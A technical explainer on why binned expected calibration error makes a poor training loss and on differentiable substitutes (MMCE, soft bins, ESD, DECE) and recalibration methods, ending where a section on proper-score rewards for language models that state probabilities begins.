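Engineers can guard against useless minimisers by adding expected calibration error (ECE) to log-loss instead of using ECE alone. They still have to minimise the sum, which for a neural network means using gradient descent. At each step, the computer takes a small random batch of training examples, works out how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss on that batch, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Log-loss suits this procedure well, but binned ECE gives only a crude direction, which on a small batch is largely due to chance.

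### One push for the whole bin

The derivative of an example's log-loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - o_k$$

where $y$ is the true class and $o_k$ is 1 for that class and 0 for the others. Take the photograph with probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox, and suppose it shows a dog. The derivatives are 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative, so it raises the dog logit and lowers the other two, mainly the cat logit.

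For ECE, with $c_i$ again standing for the confidence of prediction $i$ and $a_i$ for whether it is right (1) or wrong (0), the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{ECE}}{\partial c_i} = \pm\frac{1}{n}$$

The sign is positive for every prediction in an overconfident bin and negative for every prediction in an underconfident one. The accuracy term contributes nothing, because a tiny change in the logits almost never changes a top answer. According to *Meta-Calibration* (2021), ECE is not differentiable because predictions are sorted into bins and answers are scored as right or wrong. The derivative above holds the bin assignments and the scores fixed.

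If the dog photograph falls in an overconfident bin, the derivatives of its confidence with respect to the cat, dog and fox logits are 0.223, −0.163 and −0.060. They would be the same if the photograph showed a fox, or even a cat, because the true label matters only through its effect on the bin's average.

The ten photographs have only two classes, cat and dog, so the gap between the top logit and the other one determines the confidence. The derivative with respect to this gap is $c_i - a_i$ for log-loss and $\pm c_i(1 - c_i)$ for ECE, leaving out the factor $1/n$. Gradient descent lowers the confidence when the derivative is positive.

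| Photograph | Confidence | Top answer | Log-loss derivative | ECE derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | right | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| 4 | 0.90 | wrong | +0.90 | +0.09 |
| 7 | 0.70 | right | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| 9 | 0.60 | right | −0.40 | +0.24 |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | +0.55 | +0.25 |

ECE gives photographs 3 and 4 the same gradient, although one answer is right and the other is wrong. Its gradient is also largest for predictions near 0.5. For a wrong answer at confidence 0.99, the log-loss derivative is 0.99 and the ECE derivative is about 0.01, so training on ECE does little to correct the worst mistakes.

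The gradient of log-loss already reflects miscalibration. In the top bin, which holds photographs 1 to 5, the derivatives of log-loss add up to 0.55, or 0.11 per photograph, which equals the bin's gap between confidence and accuracy. Minimising log-loss therefore also lowers the overall confidence in that bin, but it treats right and wrong answers differently. Its overall push weakens as the gap closes, whereas the push from ECE is equally strong whether the gap is 0.3 or 0.0003, so fixed-size steps on ECE overshoot and then reverse.

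### Jumps at the bin edges

The prediction for photograph 9 has a confidence of 0.600, at the upper edge of the lowest occupied bin. Raising the confidence to 0.601 moves the prediction to the next bin, where the answers are already underconfident, and it no longer offsets the wrong answer on photograph 10. The ECE of the ten predictions jumps from 0.16 to 0.24. The same change slightly improves the log-loss, because the answer on photograph 9 is right.

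A small change to one confidence value can move a prediction across a bin edge and make ECE jump. Lane warns that the effect could be large, which is true of small samples, but one crossing changes ECE by at most $2/n$, or 0.016 in a batch of 128. Larger jumps occur when many predictions cross edges together, which can happen in training because each step changes the weights used for every prediction. *ESD* (2023) describes these discontinuities as a reason researchers have replaced hard bins with softened bins or kernels in training losses.

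### Calibration error without bins

Calibration error can jump even when it is computed without bins. Suppose two inputs are equally common, and the outcome is always 0 for the first and always 1 for the second. A model that predicts 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead predicts $0.5 - \varepsilon$ for the first and $0.5 + \varepsilon$ for the second, each forecast is $0.5 - \varepsilon$ away from the frequency of the outcome, so the exact calibration error jumps from 0 to $0.5 - \varepsilon$, however small $\varepsilon > 0$ is. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, give this example and credit Kakade and Foster with noticing the discontinuity in 2008.

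The second model is better than the first because its forecasts lean toward the correct outcomes. The table shows the predictions as they move from 0.5 to the truth, grouped into equal-width bins by forecast probability.

| $\varepsilon$ | Exact error | Error with 15 bins | Error with 10 bins | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.001 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.499 | 0.691 |
| 0.03 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.635 |
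| 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.616 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an odd number of bins, 0.5 lies inside the middle bin, so the two errors cancel as long as both forecasts stay there. This removes the jump near 0.5 but creates another at the edge of the bin. Inside the bin, the error is always zero, so its gradient is also zero and gradient descent doesn't move the forecasts. With an even number of bins, a bin edge falls at 0.5, so the jump remains there. Binning by confidence doesn't remove it either, because both top answers are right with a confidence of only $0.5 + \varepsilon$.

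Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, trace the jump in exact calibration error to its definition, which is the same as that of smooth calibration error but without the limit on how fast the weights can change. In this example, the weights that maximise the exact error switch from −1 just below 0.5 to +1 just above it. The limit rules out such a sudden change, so smooth calibration error rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

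A model with a large exact error can therefore still be close to calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues define the true distance from calibration as the smallest average change to the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated, which in this example is at most $\varepsilon$. The exact error is never below this distance, but it can be far above it for a neural network, which may give a slightly different output for every input. If binned ECE must be used, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the bin boundaries by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result. The sum is an upper bound on the true distance.

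### Noise in a batch of 128

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has confidences close to 0.7, and we sort a batch of 128 predictions into 15 bins of equal size. Each bin contains about 8.5 predictions. The share of right answers in a bin varies by chance around 0.7, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{8.5}} \approx 0.157$$

For a roughly normal variable, the average absolute deviation is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The expected gap per bin and the expected ECE of the batch are therefore both about 0.125 (0.128 with exact binomial probabilities), although the true calibration error is zero. This spurious error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, to about 0.045 for 1,000 predictions and 0.014 for 10,000.

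Averaging ECE over many batches doesn't remove its upward bias. The average of the absolute values of several numbers is at least the absolute value of their average, so with fixed bins the expected ECE of a batch is at least the ECE of the full data. Log-loss is a plain average over examples, so the expected log-loss and gradient of a random batch equal those of the full data. This is why gradient descent on log-loss can work with small batches.

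Noise can also give the ECE gradient the wrong sign. Suppose a bin contains nine predictions, each with a confidence of 0.75, and the true accuracy is 0.70. The model is overconfident, but seven or more of the nine answers are right in 46 percent of batches. In those batches, the bin looks underconfident and gradient descent raises all nine confidences.

Gradient descent on expected calibration error (ECE) computed per batch can settle on the wrong confidence. If nine predictions in a bin each have a 95 percent chance of being right, all nine are right in 63 percent of batches, so the median batch accuracy is 1. The expected gap between confidence and batch accuracy is smallest when confidence equals that median, so gradient descent would push the model towards complete certainty. With one prediction per bin, batch ECE becomes the linear score, which rewards exaggerated confidence in the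 same way.

Constant forecasts have a large finite-sample advantage in a batch of 128. If all the confidences fall in one bin, the spurious error drops from 0.125 to about 0.03.

### Bias on whole test sets

ECE is also biased on full test sets, where two biases work in opposite directions. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can understate the true calibration error but never overstate it, because errors within a bin can cancel. For any choice of bins, they construct a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They also recalibrated an ImageNet network with 64.3 percent accuracy and measured its calibration error on 25,000 photographs. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. They used the root mean square of the gaps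 between confidence and accuracy, and report similar findings for ordinary ECE.

Finer bins also increase the upward bias from chance. For the version of ECE with squared gaps, Minderer and colleagues proved that the expected excess over the binned error with unlimited data is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_m \Bigl[\alpha_m(1-\alpha_m)(1-2\delta_m) + \text{Var}(c \mid B_m)\Bigr]$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the accuracy in bin $m$ and $\delta_m$ is the difference in average confidence between its right and wrong answers. In narrow bins, $\delta_m$ and the variance of the confidences are small, so the bias is close to the sum of $\alpha_m(1-\alpha_m)/n$. It grows with the number of bins and depends on accuracy. A model that is right 95 percent of the time in every bin has less than a quarter of the bias of one that is right 70 percent of the time.

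Kumar and colleagues show that subtracting an estimate of this bias reduces the number of samples needed. To estimate the squared calibration error of a model with $B$ possible outputs to within half its value, the usual method needs samples roughly in proportion to $B$, while the corrected method needs them in proportion to $\sqrt{B}$. For ordinary ECE, which uses absolute values, they offer only a heuristic correction, but it worked well in their experiments.

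In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the net effect of the two biases by simulation. They fitted curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers and generated artificial predictions from the curves, so they knew the true calibration error. Binned ECE could be too high or too low, depending on the sample size and the number of bins. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and could still reach 2 percentage points for them with 5,000 samples. With 200 samples, an estimate of 12 percent could mean a true error of 5 or 8 percent, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

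Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less bias than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived upper bounds on the bias for both kinds of bins and found the number of bins that minimises it.

Roelofs and colleagues call it "potentially flawed" to train with naive estimates of calibration error on batches smaller than about 1,000. Their example is an earlier study that used batches of 128 with several losses, including the Brier score. The warning is sound for binned estimates, but the Brier score is an average over examples, so its batch gradient is unbiased.

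### Training a recalibrator on ECE

In *h-calibration*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested binned ECE as a training objective on a much easier problem than training a whole network. They used DIAG, an existing recalibration method that learns a function of a trained network's logits without changing its top answers. They replaced DIAG's usual log-loss objective with ECE in equal-width bins and trained DIAG on CIFAR-10 predictions from two networks.

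| Network | ECE on the training set | ECE on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet32 | fell noticeably | no corresponding fall |
| ResNet110 | stayed high | stayed high |

With WideResNet32, gradient descent lowered the training ECE, but the recalibrator overfitted. Huang and colleagues see this as a general weakness of binned objectives. Log-loss has a target for every prediction, while ECE constrains only the averages in each bin, so many different outputs give zero ECE under one set of bins, and some of them score badly under another. With ResNet110, even the training ECE hardly improved, which they tentatively attribute to the non-differentiable binning.

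This experiment is small, with one recalibrator and one data set, and it comes from a paper that proposes a rival objective. The ResNet110 result is still informative, because the recalibrator failed to lower even the quantity it was trained to minimise.

*Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024) had partial success with a simpler recalibrator, a linear transformation of the logits. It used the ECE averaged over each batch directly as the loss, relying on software that passes gradients through the sorting step. The naive version destabilised training, so the researchers added further regularisation.

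### Searching for one temperature

Engineers can still use ECE to choose a single temperature by trying a list of values, computing the ECE of each on the whole validation set and keeping the value with the lowest. This requires no gradient, so jumps in ECE do little harm, and an estimate from several thousand validation examples is far less noisy than one from a batch of 128.

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) chose temperatures this way. Focal loss is a variant of log-loss that gives less weight to examples the network gets right with high confidence. For one ResNet-50 trained with focal loss on CIFAR-100, a temperature of 1.5 cut the binned calibration error from 12.9 to 2.5 percent.

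*Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (2024) searched a grid of two parameters, the temperature and one derived from focal loss. Selecting them by validation ECE improved the final ECE by a further 20 percent on average.

Ashukha and colleagues' claim that nobody can optimise ECE-like scores directly is therefore too strong when there are only one or two parameters to tune. But binned ECE is still a biased estimate of calibration error. Roelofs and colleagues used it to choose between three recalibration methods for each of ten networks. The choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for only three networks, compared with seven when they used their own less biased measure.

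Searching also quickly becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. With 20 candidate values per parameter, a full grid has 20 points for one parameter, 400 for two and about ten trillion for ten. A neural network has millions of weights or more, so training it on calibration error requires a version of that error with a useful gradient.

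## Differentiable substitutes for binned calibration error

Researchers have proposed several versions of calibration error that gradient descent can lower during training. Some remove the jumps at bin edges, and others reduce the noise in small batches or give right and wrong answers different gradients. The scores from before 2025 come mostly from small image networks and are now outdated, so the comparisons between methods matter more than the absolute numbers. ECE is in percent from here on, except for the ten photographs.

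### Comparing predictions in pairs

The maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) avoids bins by comparing every pair of predictions in a batch. Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues, in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, proposed it in 2018:

$$\text{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(a_i - c_i)(a_j - c_j)\,k(c_i, c_j)$$

As before, $c_i$ is the confidence of prediction $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The kernel $k$ measures how close two confidences are. Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues used $e^{-|c_i - c_j|/0.4}$, which is 1 for equal confidences and 0.47 for confidences 0.3 apart. If a model is overconfident near 0.9, the differences $a_i - c_i$ in that region are negative on average, so the products of pairs of differences tend to be positive and MMCE rises. When the differences are due to chance,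 these products mostly cancel.

Like smooth calibration error, MMCE measures the largest systematic error that any allowed choice of weights can reveal, but it uses a family of weights for which the maximum has this simple formula. With unlimited data, MMCE is zero only if the model's confidence is calibrated. On the ten photographs, it is about 0.07. MMCE hardly changes when the confidence of photograph 9 rises from 0.600 to 0.601, the same change that made ECE jump from 0.16 to 0.24.

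Networks make fewer mistakes on training data than on new data, so Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues got better results by giving the right answers and the wrong answers equal total weight. This biases the measure towards lower confidence. If every prediction has the same confidence, the weighted measure is zero when that confidence is 0.5, whatever the accuracy.

In their experiments, adding weighted MMCE to log-loss lowered ECE in all 11 combinations of model and data set. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 4.6 to 1.1 percent and accuracy rose from 93.7 to 94.0 percent. *Meta-Calibration* did not reproduce this, and reported slightly higher ECE with MMCE than without it on four CIFAR-10 networks. Overfitting may explain the difference. When a network gets every training example right, all the differences $a - c$ are positive, so both MMCE and log-loss are lowest when every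 confidence is 1, and MMCE can't keep the network's confidence down.

### Soft bins

Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, kept the bins but let each prediction belong partly to several of them. If bin $j$ has its centre at $\xi_j$, a prediction with confidence $c$ belongs to it to the degree

$$u_j(c) = \frac{e^{-(c - \xi_j)^2/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-(c - \xi_m)^2/\tau}}$$

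where $\tau$ controls how soft the bins are. Photograph 9 lies on the edge between the bins centred at 0.5 and 0.7. The table shows its membership in each:

| Bins | At confidence 0.600 | At confidence 0.601 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Soft, $\tau$ = 0.0001 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.02 and 0.98 |
| Soft, $\tau$ = 0.01 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.49 and 0.51 |

The soft-binned ECE (SB-ECE) uses these memberships as weights:

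$$\text{SB-ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{S_j}{n}\,|A_j - C_j|, \qquad S_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_j(c_i)$$

Here $A_j$ and $C_j$ are the weighted accuracy and weighted average confidence in bin $j$. With $\tau = 0.01$, moving photograph 9 across the edge changes the SB-ECE of the ten predictions only from 0.171 to 0.172. A very small $\tau$ makes the step almost vertical again, so someone has to tune $\tau$.

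Soft bins remove the jumps, but a right and a wrong answer with the same confidence still get the same gradient. The other loss from Karandikar and colleagues, soft AvUC, treats them differently. It is a version of an earlier loss, accuracy versus uncertainty calibration, which sorts predictions into accurate (A) or inaccurate (I) and certain (C) or uncertain (U):

$$\text{AvUC} = \log\left(1 + \frac{n_{AU} + n_{IC}}{n_{AC} + n_{IU}}\right)$$

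The loss falls when the model is certain about its right answers and uncertain about its wrong ones. But the original version weighted each certain mistake by $1 - c$, so a model could lower the loss by becoming more confident in the mistake. For Soft AvUC, Karandikar and colleagues replaced the hard split between certain and uncertain predictions with a smooth function $t$ that rises from 0 to 1 with the entropy $h$ of the prediction. Each wrong answer now adds $(1-t)(1-\tanh h)$ to $n_{IC}$ and $t \tanh h$ to $n_{IU}$, and each right answer adds the same amounts to $n_{AC}$ and $n_{AU}$. Soft AvUC rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. It does not measure calibration error, because it isn't zero for calibrated models.

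They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 with several losses, ten times each:

| Training loss | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 78.7% | 9.10 | 5.36 |
| Log-loss + MMCE | 77.2% | 4.77 | 4.06 |
| Focal loss | 78.3% | 4.66 | 6.47 |
| Focal loss + SB-ECE | 78.6% | 2.30 | 5.16 |
| Focal loss + soft AvUC | 78.1% | 1.57 | 4.15 |

ECE here is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, with equal numbers of predictions in each bin. Focal loss alone accounts for much of the improvement. Adding soft AvUC to ordinary log-loss still left ECE at 6.10 percent.

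### Running totals instead of bins

MMCE needs a kernel width, and soft bins need a number of bins and a softness. *ESD* proposed a measure with no such settings, the expected squared difference. Suppose we sort the predictions by confidence and keep a running total of $a - c$, divided by the number of predictions. For the ten photographs, this starts at −0.055, climbs to 0.09 at a confidence of 0.85 and ends at 0.02. For a calibrated model with unlimited data, it would be zero throughout. ESD is the average square of the running total:

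$$\mathbb{E}_{c'}\Bigl[\bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}(c \le c')\,(a - c)\bigr]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

In a small batch, chance makes these squares too large, because each one includes the square of every prediction's own error. The estimator leaves those terms out and multiplies only the errors of different predictions:

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{i,\,j,\,l\ \text{all different}} (a_j - c_j)(a_l - c_l)\,\mathbf{1}(c_j \le c_i)\,\mathbf{1}(c_l \le c_i)$$

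Prediction $i$ sets the confidence up to which errors count. The estimator is unbiased, so its average over many batches equals the true value.

The running total still contains a hard comparison between confidences, yet training on ESD works. This led the researchers to test ordinary hard-binned ECE as a penalty on CIFAR-100:

| Penalty and batch size | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None, 512 | 68.6% | 22.4 |
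| Hard-binned ECE, 512 | 68.2% | 14.6 |
| Hard-binned ECE, 256 | 67.9% | 18.1 |
| Hard-binned ECE, 128 | 68.1% | 21.0 |

A penalty computed with hard bins helped considerably in large batches but hardly at all in batches of 128. With ESD as the penalty on CIFAR-10, ECE stayed between 2.9 and 3.9 percent for batch sizes from 64 to 512, compared with 5.5 percent without a penalty. Bias in small batches therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than the jumps in binned error, which earlier papers had emphasised.

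### Why log-loss stays in the objective

The usual training objective is

$$\text{log-loss} + \lambda \times \text{calibration measure}$$

with a weight $\lambda$ chosen on validation data. Without log-loss, a network could reach the minimum by giving every input the same forecast. Log-loss already contains a calibration term, so adding the penalty amounts to giving calibration more weight relative to refinement.

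In principle, the penalty doesn't reduce accuracy. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the true probabilities minimise log-loss and make MMCE, SB-ECE and ESD zero, so they minimise the sum for any $\lambda$. With these penalties, any loss of accuracy must therefore come from limited data, limited models or imperfect optimisation. This argument doesn't hold for soft AvUC. It also doesn't hold exactly for the SB-ECE variant that Karandikar and colleagues used in training, which compares each confidence with the accuracy of its bin and so penalises any spread of confidences within a bin.

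In practice, accuracy usually falls a little. Karandikar and colleagues describe the drop as less than 1 percent, but this is partly because they reported the runs with the lowest ECE among those within 1 percent of the best accuracy. At the lowest ECE on each data set, accuracy was below that of log-loss by 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-100, 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet. *ESD* allowed a drop of up to 1.5 percent on validation data, and its penalty lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 1.4 points on six data sets.

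Another difficulty is that a network trained on log-loss may already be almost perfectly calibrated on its training data. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the test ECE was about 50 times the training ECE, so a penalty computed on the training data had little to correct. Karandikar and colleagues therefore introduced interleaved training, which uses most of the training data for log-loss and a small held-out part for the calibration penalty. *ESD* set aside 10 percent of the training data for its penalty.

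### Tuning label smoothing on held-out data

*Meta-Calibration* goes further and keeps the calibration measure out of the network's own loss. Its measure, differentiable ECE (DECE), uses soft bins and also smooths accuracy. If the true class is $y$, its rank among the logits is 1 plus the number of classes with a higher logit. DECE replaces each comparison in this count with a steep S-shaped function $\sigma$:

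$$R_y = 1 + \sum_{k \ne y}\sigma(z_k - z_y), \qquad \text{soft accuracy} = \max(0,\; 2 - R_y)$$

The soft accuracy is close to 1 if the true class is ranked first and 0 if it is ranked second or lower, and it changes gradually between the two.

The method uses DECE to tune label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 for the true class with $1 - \omega + \omega/K$ and the target of 0 for every other class with $\omega/K$. Training alternates between two updates:

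1. Take a step on the network's weights to lower the log-loss on training images, with the current amount of smoothing.
2. Compute DECE on held-out images, work out how it would have changed if $\omega$ had been different in the previous step, and adjust $\omega$ to lower it.

With a separate $\omega$ for each class, this cut the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 4.20 to 0.89 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 12.56 to 3.31 percent on CIFAR-100. The error rate rose by 0.2 and 0.9 percentage points respectively, and training on CIFAR-10 took almost three times as long.

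The researchers also tried other objectives with a smaller network, ResNet-18:

| Objective | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss only | 4.99% | 4.23 | 22.85% | 8.79 |
| Log-loss + DECE in training | 10.24% | 3.80 | 29.49% | 4.40 |
| Smoothing tuned on held-out log-loss | 5.17% | 1.54 | 24.27% | 4.66 |
| Smoothing tuned on held-out DECE | 5.17% | 1.37 | 24.04% | 3.43 |

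Adding DECE directly to the training loss doubled the error rate on CIFAR-10. Tuning on held-out log-loss gave most of the benefit of tuning on DECE, so most of the improvement came from the held-out data rather than the new measure.

The gain on CIFAR-10 also depends on the bins used to measure calibration. DECE uses 15 bins, and so does the ECE measure on which it does well. When every bin holds the same number of predictions, ResNet-50's ECE with the tuned smoothing rises from 0.89 to 2.56 percent. With focal loss, the same change raises ECE only from 1.48 to 1.76 percent, and focal loss beats the tuned smoothing on all four CIFAR-10 networks. On CIFAR-100, the choice of bins makes little difference.

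### Recalibration with accuracy held fixed

Engineers can optimise the calibration measure without affecting accuracy if they use it only after training, to fit a correction that preserves the top answer. Karandikar and colleagues did this with ordinary temperature scaling, choosing the temperature that minimised SB-ECE instead of log-loss. This lowered test ECE in 35 of their 42 combinations of data set and training loss. For networks trained on log-loss, fitting the temperature with SB-ECE instead of log-loss reduced ECE from 1.95 to 1.16 percent on CIFAR-10 but increased it from 2.17 to 3.32 percent on ImageNet.

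A single temperature leaves little to optimise. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, first posted in 2025, give each input its own temperature, based on the margin $m$ between its two highest logits. A small network with 49 parameters learns the function $T(m)$. It minimises a soft-binned error in which a smooth function replaces the absolute value:

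$$\sum_{b=1}^{15}\pi_b\left(\sqrt{(C_b - A_b)^2 + \delta^2} - \delta\right), \qquad \delta = 0.001$$

where $\pi_b$ is the share of predictions in soft bin $b$. This change removes another obstacle to gradient descent, the constant push that makes steps overshoot. For a gap of 0.3 the push is still close to 1, but for a gap of 0.0003 it falls to 0.29.

Guo, Tao and colleagues argue that log-loss is the wrong objective for recalibration. When they trained their temperature function on log-loss for a Vision Transformer, log-loss fell by 15 percent between epochs 30 and 80 while ECE rose by 8 percent. This is possible because a temperature changes the probabilities of all 1,000 classes, and ECE uses only the highest of them. When the correction is restricted, minimising log-loss need not give calibrated confidences, as in the example of logistic regression on overlapping classes.

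Their comparison of objectives on ImageNet gives the following ECE:

| Correction and objective | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature, log-loss | 2.04 | 3.73 |
| One temperature, soft-binned error | 3.16 | 3.10 |
| Margin-based temperature, log-loss | 0.93 | 3.62 |
| Margin-based temperature, Brier score | 1.38 | 0.80 |
| Margin-based temperature, smoothed soft-binned error | 0.52 | 0.48 |

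For ResNet-50, most of the improvement comes from using the margin. For the Vision Transformer, most of it comes from changing the objective, but the Brier score, which is a proper score, achieves nearly all of the same improvement.

The theoretical support for the new objective is weaker than it looks. Guo, Tao and colleagues prove that a related quantity is an upper bound on smooth calibration error, up to a small correction. But that quantity compares each confidence with a single outcome, which makes it close to the improper linear score. For a calibrated model whose confidence is always 0.7, the quantity is about 0.42, although the smooth calibration error is zero. The bound needs further conditions to hold for the binned version they train with.

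The objective also has a useless minimum, at which every prediction gets the same confidence, as in mean replacement. With two classes, the confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-m/T})$, so if a model is right 80 percent of the time, the function can reach this minimum by setting $T = m/1.386$, which makes every confidence 0.8. Nothing suggests that the trained functions do this, but ECE wouldn't show it if they did. The method optimises 15 soft bins, and the main results are ECE with 15 bins, so log-loss or the Brier score is needed as a check. Guo, Tao and colleagues present the method as a way to improve reliability and don't claim that it is best on every probability score.

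The h-calibration method of Huang and colleagues targets the full-vector condition, whereas the measures above concern only the top answer. Its objective requires calibration within a bounded error instead of perfect calibration. It constrains single numbers, so it doesn't need to estimate how whole lists of probabilities are distributed. Huang and colleagues criticise soft bins because the choice of membership function can greatly affect the results and has no clear theoretical basis. They also argue that recalibrators fitted with proper scores are prone to overfitting. Their method had the lowest average error across several calibration measures, which is better evidence than the lowest error on only the measure a method optimises.

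### Special training losses after recalibration

If engineers can recalibrate a network cheaply after training, a special training loss is useful only if it still helps afterwards. Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this in 2021 with ordinary log-loss and three alternatives that discourage high confidence. The table gives ECE before and after temperature scaling. (20 Newsgroups is a collection of news texts on 20 topics.)

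| Data set | Log-loss | Label smoothing | Penalty on large logits | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.85 → 1.22 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.93 → 2.71 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 8.07 → 3.92 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 13.31 → 2.71 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Log-loss was the worst of the four on every data set before scaling and the best on three of them afterwards. Wang and colleagues attribute this to information lost under label smoothing and the logit penalty. A network trained on log-loss gives larger logits to images it learned early, which are presumably easy, than to those it learned late. Label smoothing and the logit penalty squeeze the logits into a narrow range where easy and hard images have similar values, and changing the temperature cannot separate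 them again. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that most methods for improving confidence estimates make it harder to detect a model's mistakes.

Wang and colleagues did not test MMCE, soft bins or ESD, so their result may not apply to losses that measure calibration directly. Other papers report mixed results. With *ESD*, the advantage remained after temperature scaling on all six data sets, but it was smaller. On CIFAR-100, the penalty reduced ECE from 23.8 to 13.6 percent before scaling and from 5.74 to 4.85 percent afterwards. Temperature scaling alone therefore reduced ECE much more than the penalty alone. In *Meta-Calibration*, networks with tuned smoothing had a higher ECE after scaling than ordinary networks in six of ten cases.

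The strongest early result in favour of MMCE did not replicate either. Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues reported that on 20 Newsgroups, temperature scaling only reduced ECE from 16.5 to 15.8 percent, while training with MMCE gave 6.5 percent. *Meta-Calibration* used the same type of network and found that temperature scaling cut ECE from 17.0 to 2.9 percent after training without MMCE, and from 15.0 to 5.1 percent after training with it.

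Defenders of special losses have other replies. Karandikar and colleagues' best CIFAR-100 model had an ECE of 1.57 percent without scaling, compared with 5.36 percent for the scaled log-loss model. On ImageNet, however, the scaled log-loss model was slightly better, at 2.17 percent compared with 2.26. They also found that networks trained for calibration kept a lower ECE on corrupted images than networks corrected by temperature scaling, although focal loss or MMCE often did better there than their own losses. *Meta-Calibration* adds that refitting the temperature may be impossible once a model is running on a user's device.

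Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues object that temperature scaling lowers confidence even where high confidence was justified. On CIFAR-10, their 110-layer network had a confidence above 0.99 on 72 percent of test images with MMCE, and on 40 percent with temperature scaling. With either method, more than 99.5 percent of these high-confidence predictions were correct. A clinic that acts automatically only on near-certain predictions would therefore have far fewer cases to check by hand if it used MMCE.

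The 2026 paper by Guo, Tao and colleagues includes a more recent comparison. They applied their margin-based correction to networks that had been trained with six different losses. These are the averages over four CIFAR-100 networks:

| Training loss | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 18.23 | 1.30 |
| Log-loss + MMCE | 16.68 | 1.15 |
| Label smoothing | 9.15 | 1.19 |
| Brier score | 6.00 | 0.87 |
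| Focal loss | 5.02 | 0.85 |
| Focal loss, adaptive | 4.94 | 0.95 |

The range shrinks from about 13 percentage points to less than half a point, but log-loss remains last, so the reversal that Wang and colleagues found does not appear here. The correction is more flexible than a single temperature, which may be why it can still improve the calibration of networks trained with focal loss. On ImageNet, newer training losses gave mixed results. The training loss UWG reduced the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 3.65 to 1.35 percent but raised that of a Vision Transformer from 5.62 to 6.29 percent. MDCA, another such loss, raised the Vision Transformer's ECE to 10.79 percent. The margin-based correction reduced both networks' ECE to about 0.5 percent without retraining them.

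## Scoring rules as rewards for language models that state probabilities

A language model can also write its confidence as text, for example by ending an answer with "0.7". A small change in the weights makes the model more or less likely to write "0.7" instead of "0.8", but it doesn't move the number itself, so gradient descent can't trace the score back to the weights. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it uses only the value of the score, not its derivative. With a proper score as the reward, it can also counter the overconfidence that ordinary post-training often causes. (ECE is a fraction again in this section.)

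### Learning from sampled forecasts

The model writes several responses to the same question, each with some reasoning and a final probability. Once the outcome is known, a program scores each probability and subtracts the group's average score. The difference is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, by following the average of

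$$(r_i - \bar{r})\,\nabla \log \pi(\text{response}_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group average and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the whole response. The reward only multiplies the gradient, so the computer never has to differentiate it.

Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, the reward is the log score, and the model's four responses forecast 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

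| Forecast | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average | Average after dividing by the spread |
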